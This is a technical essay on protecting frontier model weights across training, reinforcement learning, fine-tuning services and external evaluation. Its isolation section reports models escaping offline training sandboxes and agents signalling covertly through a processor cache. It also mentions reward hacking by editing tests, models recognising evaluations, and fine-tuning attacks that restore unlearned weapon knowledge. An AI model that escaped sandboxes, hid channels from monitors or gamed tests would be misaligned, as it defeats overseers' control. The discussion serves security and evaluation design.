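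A program can also monitor a training run for problems. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic system that checks the network every 30 seconds and the accelerators every 10. It also reacts if the loss or gradient norm rises fivefold, or if a calculation returns "not a number", the result of an invalid operation.

Engineers usually repair a loss spike, a sudden rise in the loss, by going back to a checkpoint from before the spike and either skipping the text that seems to have caused it or lowering the learning rate. For example, if the gradient norm jumps from 0.4 to 2.1 at step 41,260, an engineer might resume from step 41,200 and skip the text for the last ten steps before the jump. Going back 60 steps takes about 3,300 accelerator-hours, but the engineer can decide to do it from a graph. Some runs hardly need such repairs.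 Meta saw few spikes in its largest Llama 3 run and never had to intervene to correct divergence.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that these alarms come late, because the fault has already been corrupting the training by the time the loss or gradient norm jumps. The invented company in the inventory keeps one checkpoint from each week, plus the three most recent. If it saves every 100 steps, those three cover less than two hours, so it could lose most of a week's training to a fault that builds up over a day. Keeping one checkpoint for each of the past six days would prevent this, but the company would have six more copies to guard inside the enclave.

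### Restarting without logging in

Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 accelerators. It had planned 47, for maintenance or settings changes. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78 per cent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Automation handled the rest, and the job spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

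Other papers sometimes misquote these figures. Wan and colleagues, for instance, write that hardware failed every 2.78 hours, but that is the average time between all 466 interruptions, and the average for hardware faults alone was about four hours. Meta did not define "significant", so engineers may have read logs or checked a machine far more than three times.

ByteDance's system tries a series of repairs, starting with the simplest. If a health check points to a particular machine, the system removes it and restarts the job on a spare. Otherwise it runs diagnostic tests, retries the job, and then reverts to an earlier version of the code. Across 19 large training jobs, removing a machine straight away resolved 33 per cent of failures, retrying resolved 23 per cent, and reverting the code resolved 9 per cent. Two production runs on 9,600 accelerators spent up to 97 per cent of their time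 training.

When a job hangs, the system can restart it without knowing exactly what broke. It collects a stack trace from each process, which lists the functions that process is running. Most healthy machines show the same list, so the system treats any machine with a different list as possibly faulty and removes it, along with the whole group of machines it works with. This may discard six or seven healthy machines to remove one or two faulty ones, but training resumes sooner. The approach suits an enclave because nobody has to log in. But the tool that collects the traces reads the memory of the training processes, so it must be signed code that returns only function names.

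Fast recovery can conflict with the protections described earlier. ByteDance keeps recent checkpoints in the training machines' main memory and on their local disks, because fetching them from remote storage is slow. If the enclave treats those machines' main processors as untrusted, the accelerators have to encrypt each checkpoint before sending it to main memory or disk.

Not every team has automated this much. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, found that 89.9 per cent needed someone to analyse the logs in detail. The jobs ran on a shared platform and used 941 accelerators on average, so they probably included more ordinary programming mistakes than a well-tested frontier run. In the smaller Salamandra project, someone had to requeue the job by hand after every error, although the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the scheduler could have done much of this. A company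 should therefore turn the common log messages into error codes before it removes its engineers' access to the logs.

With good error codes, a short list of commands could cover most of the work. The limits below are illustrative.

| Command | Limit | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | None | Any engineer on duty |
| Replace a machine | Spares already in the enclave | Automatic |
| Resume from a checkpoint | Checkpoints from this run | Automatic for the latest, one engineer for older ones |
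| Skip some text | At most 1,000 steps' worth | One engineer |
| Change the learning rate | Between half the planned value and the full value | One engineer, or two people outside the range |
| Return to older code | Signed versions with no known security flaw | Automatic |
| Start new code | Signed versions only | Two people |

None of these commands accepts free text and, as with the quantization job, none lets an engineer choose where a file goes.

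### Changing the code during a run

Engineers often change the training program during a run. About 17 per cent of the incidents on ByteDance's platform over three months were deliberate stops to change code or data. One month-long production run had 31 of these stops, about one a day, and engineers also went back to older code 14 times. The changes eventually made that run 1.58 times as efficient as when it started. A company that froze the code at launch to avoid reviewing changes would need much more computing to do the same training.

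ByteDance applies urgent fixes immediately, but other changes wait for the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if nothing fails. An enclave could use the same delay to give colleagues up to a day to read, test and sign a small change. The change would then take effect when the job had to restart anyway. Urgent fixes would still need a reviewer on call.

Other changes are predictable enough to approve before launch. During the Llama 3 run, Meta twice doubled the amount of text per step and, in six stages, lengthened the passages the model could read. A company can sign such a schedule in advance and let engineers decide only when each stage begins.

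### Faults that show only in the numbers

A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. One such chip can spoil the whole model, because the machines average their gradients at every step, which spreads the error to every copy. Wan and colleagues found that the standard Nvidia diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of these faults. In one case, they needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

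Engineers can test a machine's arithmetic without the frontier weights. ByteDance runs one training step on each machine, using a small reference model with known weights and a fixed input, and compares the results bit by bit across machines. It removes machines with mismatched results from the job.

Some faults appear only under the conditions of the real job, so ByteDance can also replay a reduced version of it on small groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered from 0 to 23, the first replay might use groups of four neighbours, and the error might appear in the group containing machines 12 to 15. The second replay might group machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. If the error appears there too, machine 13 is at fault, because no other machine was in both groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case. Only about 1 per cent of failures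 in the 19 large jobs needed this method. An enclave can run the replays and report only the faulty machine's number.

Damage to the stored weights calls for a different check. If 16 groups of accelerators each hold a full copy of the model, the copies should be identical after every step. A program can compute a hash for each layer in each group and report any mismatch, and a group with a damaged layer can then reload it from a group with an intact copy. Matching hashes don't rule out a corrupted gradient, because it would have changed all 16 copies in the same way. To find one, the enclave can repeat the suspect steps on other machines from an earlier checkpoint and compare the hashes. This works only if training gives exactly the same result each time. ByteDance's engineers already rely on that when they go back a few steps after a code change and check that the loss repeats to the last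 bit.

If the repeated steps give the same bad result, the cause is probably the code, the data or the training method. An engineer may then want to know which weights are growing fastest. The enclave can return the positions and growth rates of the ten fastest-growing weights in a layer. A thousand such answers would describe 10,000 weights, or one in every hundred million in the model, so a cap on the number of questions keeps the leak negligible.

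### Emergency access

A few faults will be impossible to resolve with these tools, and someone will have to open a debugger with access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues give no procedure for this in their draft. If the company doesn't prepare one, its engineers will have to improvise under pressure, since 10,000 idle accelerators cost $20,000 an hour at an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour.

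A workable procedure starts only after the automatic repairs have failed. The engineer on duty writes a request that names the run, the fault, the tools she needs and a time limit, such as four hours. Two other people approve it, at least one of them a custodian, as for other sensitive work on the weights. They can do this quickly if the company keeps a rota of approvers and rehearses the procedure.

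She then works at a terminal inside the facility, with a custodian beside her. They leave phones and other wireless devices outside, and the outbound limit stays in force. Where possible, she works on a copy of the one layer or machine causing trouble. Her access expires when the time runs out, even if she hasn't finished, and an extension needs a new approval. The company then wipes the machines she used and checks their software before they rejoin the job.

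The enclave records every command in a log that neither of them can change. A third person reviews it the next day and asks which fixed operation would have made the session unnecessary, so that the company can add it. At Meta's rate of three significant interventions in 54 days, a 100-day run would need five or six sessions. At four hours each, people would have direct access for about 22 hours, compared with 2,400 hours if access were permanent. Much more frequent sessions would suggest that the telemetry is inadequate or that people are using emergencies to avoid review.

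### Training at several sites

All this assumes that the run fits at one site, because the SL5 draft keeps each weight enclave at a single site with no network link to any other. A link fast enough for training would also be fast enough for someone to steal the model over it. But power and space at a single site are limited, and companies want to combine several sites. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lists energy and infrastructure limits among the reasons for training across distant sites.

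In ordinary training, all the machines combine their gradients at every step. If the example model's gradients take two bytes per weight and each step lasts 20 seconds, a site has to send about 2 TB per step, or 100 GB per second.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) reduces this traffic by letting each site train its own copy for many steps before they exchange results. Suppose a weight starts at 2.00 at two sites. After 24 steps, it is 2.10 at the first and 2.06 at the second. The average change is 0.08, so both sites could continue from 2.08. In practice, a second optimizer also takes earlier changes into account, so it usually moves the weight by a somewhat different amount.

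*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes the newest large version, from Google. The team divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step, so the whole model was synchronised every 24 steps. No site had to wait for the others. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could also drop failed machines. The resulting models did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones at sizes of up to 9 billion parameters, which is less than a hundredth of the size of the example model.

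The sites can also compress the changes they exchange. The team found that compressing them to four bits per weight raised the loss by 0.09 per cent, while two bits raised it by 32 per cent. At four bits, the example model's changes fill 0.5 TB, and each site must send about 1 GB per second to share them every 24 steps, or 480 seconds. That is roughly a hundredth of the traffic in ordinary training but 65,000 times the outbound limit, under which a single exchange would take a year.

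The mismatch is hard to avoid because each full exchange is about the size of the model. A change to the weights isn't a complete model, but a thief with an old checkpoint could use the changes to update it. Among more recent papers, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* requires less exact agreement between sites, mainly to reduce waiting, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for better ways to combine their results, but neither removes the problem.

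Encrypted drives could carry the data instead. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by physical media as a speculative option for reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a day is 4,320 steps, or 180 times the interval in Google's experiments, and the copies might drift too far apart to combine well. If a drive spent six hours in transit, its contents would be more than 1,000 steps old on arrival, whereas Google allowed for a delay of two steps. A thief might also need only a few of the 200 drives that two sites would send during a 100-day run.

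A company aiming at SL5 would do better today to pre-train in one facility and use other sites for work that doesn't need the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against the most capable states. If a later draft allows such links between enclaves, DiLoCo would make them easier to protect, because a company would have to encrypt and monitor 1 GB per second instead of 100. But an attacker who redirected the 1 GB-per-second link could still copy the model in about eight minutes.

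## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: separating the algorithm from the weights

A newly pre-trained model can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Companies change this with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Pre-training is a single long job, but at this stage many researchers may each want to try a different method on the same model. They mostly change the examples, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for learning from the scores, none of which contains any weights.

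### The parts of a reinforcement-learning system

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. The model makes 64 separate attempts at each bug. In each attempt, it reads files, writes commands, sees what they do and eventually stops. Researchers call the record of an attempt a rollout. After each attempt, a grader runs the program's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

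The researcher's algorithm determines what the model should learn from the rewards. A common approach is to calculate each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same bug. If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of -0.25. The training software then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The algorithm only converts 64 rewards into 64 advantages, which any laptop can do.

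| Part | What it does | Access to the weights being trained | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Runs the forward and backward passes and the optimizer | Holds the weights and the optimizer state | Weight enclave |
| Rollout servers | Generate the model's attempts | Hold a recent copy of the weights | Weight enclave |
| Task environments | Carry out the model's commands and return the results | None | Sandboxes outside the enclave |
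| Graders | Score the attempts | None | Depends on the grader |
| Researcher's algorithm | Chooses tasks and computes advantages | None | Researcher's own machine |

Graders vary the most. Some are programs that run tests or compare an answer with the correct one, and these need no model. Others are models, such as one that judges how helpful an answer is. If the grader is a frontier model, its weights need as much protection as the weights being trained, but the researcher only has to query it. She writes the scoring instructions, and the grader runs in an enclave and returns the scores.

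### Training through a service

In October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a commercial service that divides the work in this way. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), it is meant to spare developers the work of running a computing cluster. The customer writes an ordinary Python program containing her data, task environments and training loop, and runs it on her own computer, which needs no accelerator. The service holds the model, spreads the computation across many accelerators and carries out a few operations on request.

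The main operations are the same ones the trainer and rollout servers perform. "Forward-backward" takes a batch of examples and the name of a loss function, and computes the gradients. "Optimizer step" uses those gradients to update the model. "Sample" generates text, and "save" stores the current state. A reinforcement-learning experiment built on such a service could look like this:

```
model = service.new_adapter(base = "frontier-model", rank = 32)

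repeat 500 times:
    sampler    = model.save_for_sampling()
    tasks      = choose_tasks(64)
    rollouts   = attempt(tasks, sampler, attempts_per_task = 64)
    rewards    = grade(rollouts)
    advantages = rewards - average_reward_for_same_task
    model.forward_backward(rollouts, advantages, loss = "policy_gradient")
    model.optimizer_step(learning_rate = 0.00001)

model.save_state()
```

Only the calls to `model` and `sampler` reach the weights. The researcher can rewrite the other lines without a review, because they run on a machine that never receives the weights. For example, she could count harder tasks more heavily, drop tasks that the model always solves, or penalise long answers.

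Other developers have built on this division. The open-source reinforcement learning tool retrain can use Tinker for the weights, sampling and updates while the dataset and reward scoring stay on the user's machine. Baseten, which rents out computing for AI models, offers nearly the same operations as Tinker. A company could also host the interface itself. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* describes a server that accepts Tinker's client software at an address the user chooses, so researchers could keep most of their code and point it at an enclave.

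The interface also makes stand-in models easier to use. Thinking Machines says Tinker customers can switch models by changing a single string in their code. A researcher could therefore develop her whole experiment on a small open model, then switch to the frontier model for the final run. The company would need to approve only that switch.

Tinker is evidence that researchers can work this way, but weaker evidence that the arrangement is secure. It trains open-weight models, which anyone can download, so its designers had little reason to stop customers from extracting the weights. A company that put a secret model behind the same interface would have to check what every operation returns.

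### Which research fits

Customers get "full control over the training loop", as Thinking Machines says, but they don't control everything inside each operation.

| What the researcher wants to change | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, their order and their proportions | Yes | They are inputs to the service |
| Tasks, environments and graders | Yes | They run outside it |
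| The rule that turns rewards into advantages | Yes | The service receives only the results |
| The loss function | Partly | The service offers a fixed list, and other losses need more traffic or a review |
| The optimizer | Only its settings | Tinker's step uses Adam |
| The model's architecture | No | The service decides how the layers compute |
| Kernels, number formats or the division of work among chips | No | This code runs beside the weights |

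The loss function is the difficult case. Tinker's built-in losses include cross-entropy, which rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the next token in an example, and policy-gradient losses, which use the advantages. A researcher may want a loss that nobody has tried, but a service that ran whatever loss function she supplied could leak the weights, as RAND warned.

The service can instead return the probability that the model gave each token in the batch. The researcher's program then computes the gradient of her loss with respect to those probabilities and sends it back for the backward pass. This keeps her code away from the weights, but it uses a lot of bandwidth. The loop above produces 4,096 rollouts per step, so at 20,000 tokens per rollout and four bytes per probability, each step would send out 328 MB. If the enclave can send only 16 kB per second, so that stealing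 a compressed copy of the model would take about a year, sending the probabilities for one step would take almost six hours.

The researcher could test the new loss that way on an open model, where nobody needs to limit the traffic. If the loss works, colleagues can review it and add it to the service's list as signed code. It then runs inside the enclave, and she needs only a few averages back.

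Replacing the layers of a finished model usually takes a lot of retraining, so work on new architectures, like most work on kernels, should use the small and random models described earlier. The people who maintain the training service also develop on stand-ins, but each new version of their code needs a review before it runs in the enclave.

A service of this kind also lets people alter a model without seeing its weights. Someone could train the model to ignore its safeguards, or to behave badly when it reads a particular phrase. Each experiment should therefore change only its own version of the model. Moving a version into production should require separate approval and new tests.

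### Adapters

The first line of the example creates an adapter instead of a second copy of the model. Tinker uses LoRA, which stores an adapter's extra weights as pairs of lists. Multiplying the two lists in a pair gives a full table of adjustments. For example, the lists (0.1, 0.2) and (3, 1) give:

| | × 3 | × 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1 ×** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **0.2 ×** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The model adds this table to a block of four frozen weights. The lists save nothing at this size, but in the trillion-weight example model, a block of 26,400 by 26,400 weights contains 697 million numbers, while 32 pairs of lists contain 1.7 million. The number of pairs is the adapter's rank.

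A rank-32 adapter covering all the main blocks of the example model has about 1.8 billion parameters, or 3.6 GB at two bytes each. The invented company in the inventory kept 20 fine-tuned versions of its model, which filled 40 TB. As adapters, they would fill 73 GB and could all share one frozen copy of the model, leaving the company with 19 fewer copies of the full weights to guard.

Adapters can be enough for substantial training, even on very large models. LMSYS (2026), an open-source group that develops software for serving models, used LoRA adapters to train Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Twelve hours of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is ten more right answers, and the result is weak evidence about longer training on many kinds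 of task. An adapter can learn less than the full model, so a company will probably still want to update all the weights in its main training runs.

The same operations can do full fine-tuning, but each fully fine-tuned version needs its own weights and optimizer state, about 14 TB for the example model. Tinker's documentation at launch listed full fine-tuning as a planned feature.

### What a downloaded adapter gives away

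Tinker's customers can download the adapters they train and run them elsewhere. This is harmless to Thinking Machines because the base models are public. A company with a secret base model has to consider what someone could learn from the adapter alone.

An adapter doesn't work without the model it adjusts, but a thief can learn the width of each layer from the lengths of the adapter's lists of numbers, and can usually work out how many layers there are from the number of lists. A thief who already has the base model, or steals it later, can also use the adapter to get the finished version without paying for the training.

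Some information about the frozen weights gets into the adapter too. The adapter's gradients depend on the activations entering each layer, which depend on the weights of earlier layers. Someone who chose the training examples carefully and downloaded the adapter after every step might work out some of those activations. With enough matching inputs and outputs for a layer, they could in principle solve for its weights, just as an input of 3 and an output of 6 show that a single weight is 2. The optimizer and rounding would make the activations harder to work out, and it is unclear how much of a large model anyone could recover this way.

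An attacker who controls the service can more easily steal the model's own weights by putting them in files labelled as adapters. A gate that checks only size and format will let these files through. A four-bit copy of the example model would fit into 137 of them. At 16 kB per second, each genuine adapter would also take 2.6 days to transfer out.

Researchers rarely need the adapter file itself. The service can keep it in the enclave and give the researcher a name to use when sampling from the adapter, testing it or continuing its training. Baseten's interface already has separate commands for using a trained version and for downloading it, so a company that copied this design could leave out the download command.

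### Keeping the rollout servers up to date

Placing the trainer and the rollout servers in different buildings is difficult because they hold the same model and the trainer keeps changing its weights. The algorithm learns best from the current model's attempts, since an older version may make mistakes that the current one no longer makes. In the example loop, the rollout servers therefore get new weights before every step. To avoid leaving accelerators idle, many systems let the servers fall a few steps behind, but not hundreds.

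Developers have made these updates fast. Moonshot AI's Checkpoint-engine, released in 2025, updates the company's one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model across thousands of accelerators in about 20 seconds. It usually broadcasts the new weights to all the servers at once. If a server joins later, such as after a restart, it can send the weights directly to that server without interrupting the others.

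Broadcasting scaled well in benchmarks from Analytics Vidhya's *Efficiently Updating LLM Weights*. The update took 15.5 seconds with 16 accelerators, enough to run one copy of the model, and 21.5 seconds with 256. Sending the weights directly took about 35 seconds in both cases.

At one byte per weight, Kimi K2 fills about 1 TB, so each running copy in the larger test received about 47 GB per second. That is almost three million times the outbound limit of 16 kB per second. Under that limit, sending the weights once to rollout servers outside the enclave would take about two years.

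Engineers can reduce the traffic by sending only the weights that changed. Reinforcement learning steps are often so small that many of the changes disappear when the trainer rounds its precise weights to two bytes for the rollout servers. For example, in a common two-byte format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.0001. If each training step moves the precise weight by 0.000001, the rounded weight changes about once every 120 steps.

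Suppose 1 per cent of the weights change at each step. The trainer has to send 10 billion new values at two bytes each, plus about one byte each for their positions. That comes to 30 GB instead of 2 TB, which is much faster to send over an ordinary network but would still take about three weeks per step through the outbound limit. Sending only a rank-32 adapter would take 2.6 days, the same as downloading one.

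So the trainer and rollout servers have to share an enclave. They can even share accelerators. LMSYS's training of Kimi K3 used the same chips to generate attempts and to train the model on them.

A company with several sites could give each one its own trainer and rollout servers and exchange the weight changes daily on encrypted drives, an option Thiergart and colleagues mention as speculative. This is less far-fetched than it would be for pre-training, because each reinforcement learning step takes longer. Generating 20,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes nearly seven minutes. If a whole step takes ten minutes, each site would run 144 steps between exchanges, compared with 4,320 steps of pre-training at 20 seconds each. The sites' weights might still diverge too much for their changes to combine well.

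### What crosses to the task environments

Task environments run the model's unreviewed code, so they stay outside the enclave, and what the model writes has to cross the boundary. In the example loop, each step produces:

4,096 rollouts × 20,000 tokens × 2 bytes = 164 MB

At 16 kB per second, this takes nearly three hours, but the model can generate it in about seven minutes if all the rollouts run at once, so the accelerators would be idle most of the time.

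But the environment doesn't need the model's reasoning or its notes to itself. If only the 5 per cent of tokens that form tool calls cross the boundary, the traffic falls to 8.2 MB, which takes under nine minutes to send. The exit would still be slightly slower than the model, but the training would be practical.

The share of tokens that are tool calls, taken here as 5 per cent, depends on the task. An agent that searches a large codebase may write only short commands, while one that writes whole programs has to send them out. If tool calls make up a quarter of the tokens, each step needs about 43 minutes. Several experiments running at once would also have to share the outbound bandwidth. A company that accepted a theft time of one month instead of a year could send about 190 kB per second. At that rate, one step of ten experiments with 5 per cent tool calls would take about seven minutes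 in total.

Some tasks, such as mathematics problems, need no environment, because a signed program inside the enclave can compare the model's answer with the correct one. The researcher's algorithm then needs only the rewards, and 4,096 of them, at four bytes each, can leave the enclave in about a second.

Researchers will still want to read some rollouts. A model can earn rewards in unintended ways, for example by editing the tests so they always pass, and a graph of the average reward would show this as progress. Twenty complete rollouts from each step take up 0.8 MB and add about 50 seconds. A program inside the enclave can choose some at random and others because they look unusual, such as attempts that earned a high reward after very few commands.

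### Isolating the environments

Even an environment that holds no weights gives the model a place to run code, and capable models have used such places to break out. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, but paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

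OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes both for model-written code and for software that the model's output could compromise. The second category matters for graders because a grader opens and reads whatever the model produces, so a model could exploit a flaw in the grader by writing a specially crafted file. A grading program that handles complicated files therefore belongs in a sandbox, even if the company's own engineers wrote it.

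By the autumn, OpenAI had removed live internet access from all frontier training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three barriers. Sandboxes restrict what the model's programs may do. Virtual machines, which imitate separate computers in software, isolate the work from the real computer underneath. Network and cloud controls around both cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

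The models can still practise using the web, because OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages that they can search and browse. They also have applications and coding tools, and they can communicate only with agents they have permission to contact, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". This suggests that a company can train frontier agents on an air-gapped network.

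Small gaps were enough to defeat earlier versions of this isolation. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Its red-teaming agents, which attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, found flaws in almost all of these services, and those flaws gave them limited internet access. On 20 September, a model in training escaped its offline environment through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened the barriers and resumed on 1 October.

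The red-teaming agents also escaped from virtual machines and found previously unknown software flaws. But they found no way to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI was testing its own system, and the result depends partly on the monitors. The company says it will keep testing and has reserved substantial computing power for it.

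The first stage of monitoring belongs in the enclave. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors examine the model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Activations are far too large to send out of the enclave, so the detectors must run on the rollout servers. The investigators also read the model's reasoning, which is another reason to keep them inside. If they report a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

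The red team found that agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated through a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. One agent changed what was in the cache, and another measured how long its own data took to load. A slow load could stand for a 1 and a fast one for a 0. Network controls could not block this communication because no message crossed the network. This finding affects where a company should put its environments.

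The same trick could carry data out of a weight enclave if a task environment shared a processor with a rollout server. A compromised program on the server could read the weights and signal them bit by bit to the environment, bypassing the limit on outbound data. Task environments should therefore run on separate physical machines from the model, even if virtual machines would be cheaper and faster.

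## Evaluation and red-teaming: how much access a tester needs

Evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves, and red-teamers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Some testers work for the company, and others for government institutes or independent research groups. They can all get valid answers to most of their questions with less access than they may first ask for.

### Five kinds of test

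| Test | What the tester needs | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and agent tasks | Answers to prompts | Query access |
| Tests with safeguards off | Answers from a version that doesn't refuse | Query access |
| Calibration tests | The probabilities of certain answers | Query access that also returns numbers |
| Worst-case tests | A short training run, then a test | Fixed operations |
| Searches for hidden behaviour | Training data, earlier checkpoints, possibly activations | Fixed operations, or own code beside the weights for new methods |

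A failed test is hard to interpret while the safeguards are on. If a model gives no useful answer about growing a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, it may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. A company can switch off the filters for testers or offer a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

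These testers still only send prompts, but their logins become more valuable to a criminal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models. A key to a helpful-only model would have let the thief ask for help with a cyberattack.

A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right. A tester can estimate those probabilities by asking each question 100 times and counting the answers, but reading the probabilities directly from the model takes less compute and is more exact.

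Probabilities also help testers detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If the service returns the probability of the words that open a compliant answer, she can detect the behaviour with one query.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists more accurate estimates among the benefits of sharing probabilities, but warns that testers could use the probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. For a calibration test, the enclave can instead sort 1,000 answers into ten groups by probability and return only each group's size, average probability and share of right answers. These 30 numbers take up 120 bytes at four bytes each.

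### The case against query-only audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. It uses "black-box" to mean query access and "white-box" to mean access that lets an auditor see and change everything inside the model.

Their main objection is that nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^106 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Testing can therefore find failures but can't prove that none remain. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying flaw.

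An auditor with gradients can search for failures more efficiently than by trial and error, because gradients show which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely. With activations, she can look for a concept directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by echoing their politics. If no program could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any list of neutral answers.

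The argument is right about the limits of queries, but parts of it are weaker for language models. Gradient attacks dominate in research on image models, where an attacker can change each pixel slightly. Text comes in whole tokens, which can't be changed slightly, and Casper and colleagues accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. A tester can do that with an open stand-in and query access.

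Testers with deeper access still can't prove a model is safe. Casper and colleagues call the methods for reading a model's internals imperfect, and a fine-tuning test that finds nothing may have used the wrong examples.

Query tests also have the advantage of examining the system as people will use it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, partly for this reason and partly because it carries less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two papers therefore disagree less than their positions suggest, since both see some use in queries and neither claims that they answer every question.

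Casper and colleagues also list the techniques that each kind of access allows. What they call "de facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy its parameters. It allows every other technique on the list that full access allows. Their argument against query-only audits therefore doesn't require handing over the weights.

### Testing a model by retraining it

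The strongest experimental evidence concerns worst-case tests. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that change only the prompt with attacks that change the model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used eight methods of unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) to target biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one published model, for a total of 65.

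They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt attacks and six "tampering" attacks, which altered the activations or the weights. The table shows scores on a four-option multiple-choice test for the best checkpoint from some of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
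| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting left most of the knowledge in the model, but a tester with only queries would have concluded that it had worked, since the model scored little better than guessing even under attack. The model in the last row resisted much better, but it often had trouble writing fluent text, so few people would want to use it.

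Recovering the knowledge took very little training. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the training text came from biology papers, so the models may have learned some new information, but a model can learn little in one step.

Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, then contributed prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat those in 60 of the 65 models.

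The estimate can be far too high for a model that people can only query. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning gave 66 per cent and the best prompt attack gave 28 per cent. The higher figure applies if the company sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. For a closed model without fine-tuning, it is a warning that a better prompt attack might exist. All 65 models are versions of one model with 8 billion parameters, and Che and colleagues note that other models may behave differently.

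A tester can run a fine-tuning attack through the same training service that researchers use. She sends up to 128 examples and a few settings and gets back a score. The service can then delete the adapter, which is the most dangerous thing the test produces.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

The access a tester needs is harder to specify when she doesn't know what she is looking for. A model may behave well during tests because it recognises them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation affected their behaviour. More queries of the same kind won't solve this. Activations might show that the model has recognised the test, and earlier checkpoints might show when the behaviour began.

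In Anthropic's auditing experiment of March 2025, teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective. But the team with only query access also lacked the training data, so the comparison can't separate the value of the model's internals from the value of the data. A cleaner experiment would give two teams the same data and let only one measure activations.

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. None of this material contains the weights, so a tester can read all of it in a secure room without entering the enclave that holds them. The material is still valuable and secret, but protecting it is a separate problem from protecting the weights.

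### Structured access

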